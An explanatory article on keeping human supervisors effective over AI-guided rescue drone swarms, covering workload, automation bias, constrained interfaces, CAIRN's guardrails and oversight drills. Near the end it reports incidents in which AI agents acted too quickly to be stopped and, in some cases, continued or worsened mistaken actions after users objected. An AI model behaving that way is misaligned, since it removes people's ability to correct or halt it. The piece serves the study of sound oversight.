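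Questions also arrive unevenly. If they come at random, 15 seconds apart on average, and each takes exactly 12 seconds to answer, a drone waits an average of about 24 seconds before the operator gets to it. A sudden storm could make all 20 drones send questions at once. At 15 seconds per answer, the last drone would then wait nearly five minutes.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots and had a workload that repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. American rules for small civilian drones largely avoid this problem, according to the paper, because one person may fly only one drone at a time without a waiver.

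Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested a simple part of supervising drones, which is noticing when one disappears. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. A supervisor who copes with 16 drones may therefore struggle if a colleague hands over eight more at once.

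The study can't establish how many drones an emergency service can safely supervise, because its participants were members of the public and real software could flag a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical, because the number depends on the task, the display and how the drones behave.

Better displays may let one person supervise more drones. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones on a building inspection, using a mixed-reality model that showed the mission, hazards and surroundings in layers. The display helped them follow the situation, but six pilots are too few to show how many mistakes it would prevent.

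### Fewer choices and less felt responsibility

Removing bad options from the screen can also save a supervisor time. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's decisions and sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online, with no drone experience required, and analysed the results of 274.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone, along with readings such as its battery level, altitude and wind speed. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as a broken camera, bad weather or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, six possible actions replaced the video, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one.

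A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In each of the first nine rounds, one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so that the researchers could ask all participants about responsibility for a failure.

People with only one available action made more correct decisions and decided faster. They also felt less responsible for the final crash, and felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about why it happened. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or felt responsibility. All four groups held the AI's developer about equally responsible.

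The gain in accuracy came from the experiment's design. If the only button is always right, anyone who presses it succeeds, and a drone acting without a supervisor would do just as well. Supervision matters when the AI removes the right action, which the first nine rounds did not test. If the AI did this in 5 of 100 emergencies, even an alert supervisor with one button could not save any of those five drones.

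Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in only about 50 of 2,800 decisions. Doing so would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and, like Green, question laws that require a human overseer, who may have no real influence.

In the last round, people who had two or more actions available felt more responsible for a crash that none of them could have prevented. A company could exploit this by adding a second, useless button. The supervisor, a moral crumple zone, would then accept the blame without having any more control.

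Removing choices may do further harm over time. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that people who had only one action available found the task less meaningful than those who had two or six, and that the gap grew over the ten rounds. The paper also cites a case study of loan officers who began manipulating the data they entered into an AI system to regain some influence over its decisions. Australia's aged-care assessors, who can't override their algorithm, may be tempted to do the same.

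The participants faced ten emergencies in about 40 minutes, and nothing real was at stake. A rescue supervisor may wait hours for one emergency, so boredom could be a much bigger problem than in the experiment.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Other researchers have given people wrong advice to measure automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

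| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with right suggestions | Correct readings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases. The researchers chose how many errors to plant and which ones, so the percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals or drones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

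Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training includes work with AI, but they may differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that training made the difference.

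Teaching supervisors to distrust machines would create a different danger. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

People also accept more errors when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. A drone operator should therefore be able to reject a plan as easily as approve it, an option that clinicians who review Medicare denials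 may not have.

Some mistakes give no sign that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect that the available checks didn't catch, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily spotted the failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that couldn't expose them.

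A supervisor can see when a drone hits a tree, but if it flies a neat search pattern over the wrong valley, they could watch its camera for an hour without noticing the mistake. To find it, they would have to compare the search area with the places the missing person could have reached.

### What a drone may decide by itself

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) sets out in advance which decisions a drone may make alone. The paper's system, CAIRN, runs searches for lost people. Machine-learning software recognises objects in the drones' pictures, and a large language model judges whether they are clues and what to do about them.

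The language model needs limits because its answers can contradict each other. When the researchers told it that a missing cyclist had a red bicycle and asked about a blue one, one answer treated the blue bicycle as relevant and another correctly ruled it out.

The first limit depends on how certain the system is about the search as a whole. CAIRN gives a probability to each of five strategies, as in these two examples from the paper:

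| Where to search | One strategy dominates | No strategy dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Region around the last known point | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Waterways | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Trails | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Shelters | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Contours of the land | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The researchers measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is low when one option dominates and high when several are about equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, with p as the probability of each strategy:

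entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln 5

This gives 0.69 for the first example and 0.99 for the second. When entropy is low, a drone may follow the dominant strategy or switch to it, but it needs a person's approval to switch to another. When entropy is high, it may switch among the leading strategies without approval if it notifies the operator. In the second example, it would need permission only to search along contours.

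The drone therefore has more freedom when the system is less certain. This makes sense if the options are equally good, because asking a busy operator to choose between ones with probabilities of 22% and 23% wastes time. But the probabilities may also be close because the system's assessment of the situation is wrong, and then the operator should check it.

Suppose the region search dominates, as in the first example, and a drone finds the missing child's red hat in a lake. For a clue with high relevance and confidence, CAIRN multiplies the probability of the waterways strategy by 1.8, then rescales all five so that they add up to 1:

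(0.12 × 1.8) ÷ (1 + 0.12 × 0.8) ≈ 0.20

The region search falls to 0.59 but still dominates, so the drone must request permission before it changes strategy. Something similar happened when the researchers used seven drones in a simulated search for a lost girl. A red hat by the lake triggered an alert, the operator approved a search of the water, and a drone found the girl on the shore.

CAIRN also weighs the drawbacks of an action against its likely benefit. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a blurred red object. If the drawbacks of the detour are too great, the drone stores the picture and location for review by a person or the central planner. Separate language-model advisers check a plan for safety, legal and ethical objections. If their assessments conflict, for example about crossing protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, the operator decides.

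Finally, a *safety envelope* sets fixed limits on altitude, range, forbidden areas and battery reserve. Nothing the language model concludes can override them.

When a decision goes to the operator, the drone delays the action. The screen shows the clue, its location, the proposed plan, the reasons for it and the resources it is expected to use. This lets the operator judge the plan without first working out what the drone has been doing.

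The simulation showed that the rules work together, but not that they find more people. The researchers placed the clues themselves, set many of the probabilities by judgement and had not yet compared CAIRN with an ordinary grid search. Each language-model step also took 30 to 45 seconds, so five steps would take two and a half to nearly four minutes, though newer models may be faster.

### Checking a plan by another method

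A language model that reviews its own plan may repeat its original mistake. Several of the same researchers therefore built an outside check, described in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025). It estimates, without a language model, how likely the missing person is to be in each area, based on the time since the last sighting, how fast someone can cross the terrain, and where lost people of that kind tend to go. A plan to search for a toddler across a river the child could hardly have crossed gets a low score.

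The system then accepts the plan, rejects it or alerts the operator. The drone continues its current task while it waits for an answer. Unlike CAIRN's entropy rule, this design involves the operator more when uncertainty is high.

The researchers tested it on ten invented missions, five of them based on real searches. When clues lay where the person could plausibly have gone, the check approved 53% of the plans, sent 43% to the operator and rejected 5%. When clues were farther away, it approved 26%, sent 30% to the operator and rejected 44%.

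If the same share of questions from the 20 drones in the first example still reached the operator, the time for each answer would rise from 15 seconds to about 35:

15 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 35

More plans passed the check when the system first updated its estimate to include the clue. That helps if the clue is genuine, but if wind has blown a hat across a lake, the language model may misread the clue, and the supposedly independent check will then use the same misreading.

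Another way to reduce the questions is to have the operator approve one plan for a whole group of drones. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, built a prototype with five AI agents. If the operator asks for a search of the eastern tree line, a coordinating agent divides the work. One agent finds the tree line on the map, another chooses the drones and prepares their movements, and conventional software calculates the details. The other two agents handle scheduled tasks and write a summary of what happened. The operator must approve a preview of the plan before any drone moves.

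An operator can give one approval instead of several, but a careless one can now send the whole group of vehicles to the wrong place. The researchers have used the prototype to control real vehicles but do not report how often operators catch a bad plan. They also warn that strong alerts can focus operators on one problem so that they miss the wider situation. A screen that flashes for every question could therefore make it even harder to notice a drone in the wrong valley.

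### What the supervisor sees of a casualty

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (November 2026), Longo reviewed research on *human-swarm teaming*, in which people supervise groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Longo argues that having a human in the loop is not enough, partly because the software has already filtered and ranked everything the supervisor sees.

Supervisors who use drones for triage may get poor readings. In one experiment that Longo cites, a drone's heart rate estimates had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the readings. If the screen shows each casualty only as a coloured icon, the supervisor can't tell a weak pulse from a poor reading. If readings fail more often for people with darker skin, those people may wait longer for help.

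Longo would let drones search, map and detect hazards on their own but keep people in charge of rescue priorities and the risks that responders take. In the report's example division of responsibility, interface engineers answer for whether the display shows uncertainty, operators for when they intervene, the mission commander for the objectives and acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures. If an icon hid a failed reading and misled an operator, the operator would therefore not be the only person to answer for the result.

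Some projects propose measuring an operator's brain activity or heart rate and giving the drones more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded. This could help when 20 questions arrive at once. But Longo warns that an employer could later use the measurements to rank or discipline staff, and that operators may not understand why the drones have taken over a task.

### When robots explain a failure

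After a failed mission, the supervisor needs to know what to change before the next one. Cranefield and Oren use a hypothetical earthquake to show how machines could help.

In the example, a supply delivery is running hours late, and the operator asks the supply robot why it did not take a more direct route. It answers that a casualty robot was in the way, and the casualty robot explains that it was on an urgent rescue.

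The operator accepts this and keeps asking about the rest of the delay until they reach the rule about the age of maps. The operator then lowers the limit from one day to one hour.

Under the new rule, a robot with a two-hour-old map could request a flight on the next mission. But if an aftershock blocks a road half an hour after the last survey, the new rule will fail in the same way as the old one. Allowing a flight after any aftershock would address the cause more directly. The operator could discover this by replaying the failed mission with different timings before sending the new rule to every robot.

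Later missions in the example expose other faults. In cold weather, a mapping drone's battery runs down and the drone falls. The operator's supervisor finds that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator sends all the drones a corrected check. The supervisor also requires operators to consult a technician before postponing maintenance.

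This process can correct a faulty rule across the whole team at once and clear a robot or operator that was not at fault. It works best for fixed rules, which a robot can report exactly. A language model's explanation of its own choice may sound convincing but be wrong, so investigators also need the sensor data and the commands.

A robot's explanation is evidence, but it does not make the robot legally answerable, because a court can't make a robot pay damages. Similarly, a council can't discipline its AI agent. Wounded people would have to bring their claims against the relief agency, the manufacturer or the operator. The explanation could help them by showing that the robot followed the one-day rule. The court would then ask who set that limit and whether they had been careless.

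### What a supervisor needs

Longo draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. For rescue machines, an agency can turn these into five practical requirements and test them in a drill.

| The supervisor needs | What this means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
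| Information | The screen shows the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | Send one drone to search the wrong valley |
| Time | Questions arrive slowly enough for careful answers | Make all the drones ask at once |
| Skill | The supervisor knows how the system tends to fail | Mix wrong recommendations with right ones |
| Authority | The supervisor can reject a plan without a manager's permission | Propose a bad plan that the commander appears to support |
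| A safe way to stop | The command works and leaves the machine in a safe state | Order a stop while the main radio link is down |

A supervisor who fails with 20 drones may pass with 10. The agency would then have to hire a second supervisor, fly fewer drones or reduce the number of questions. More training would not help much if the supervisor still had only 15 seconds per answer.

The ability to stop a machine also needs testing because it sometimes fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents involving AI agents. In 60 of them, nobody could intervene in time because the agent acted too quickly or did not pause for approval. In another 42, people recognised the problem but failed to regain control. In 25 of those, the agent continued its mistaken actions or made them worse after the user objected. These incidents can't show how often stop commands work in normal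 use, but they are a good reason not to send a drone's stop command through the language model that made the plan.

The safe state depends on what the machine is doing. A drone heading for a helicopter has to move out of the way, while a robot holding up a slab above a casualty has to stay where it is.
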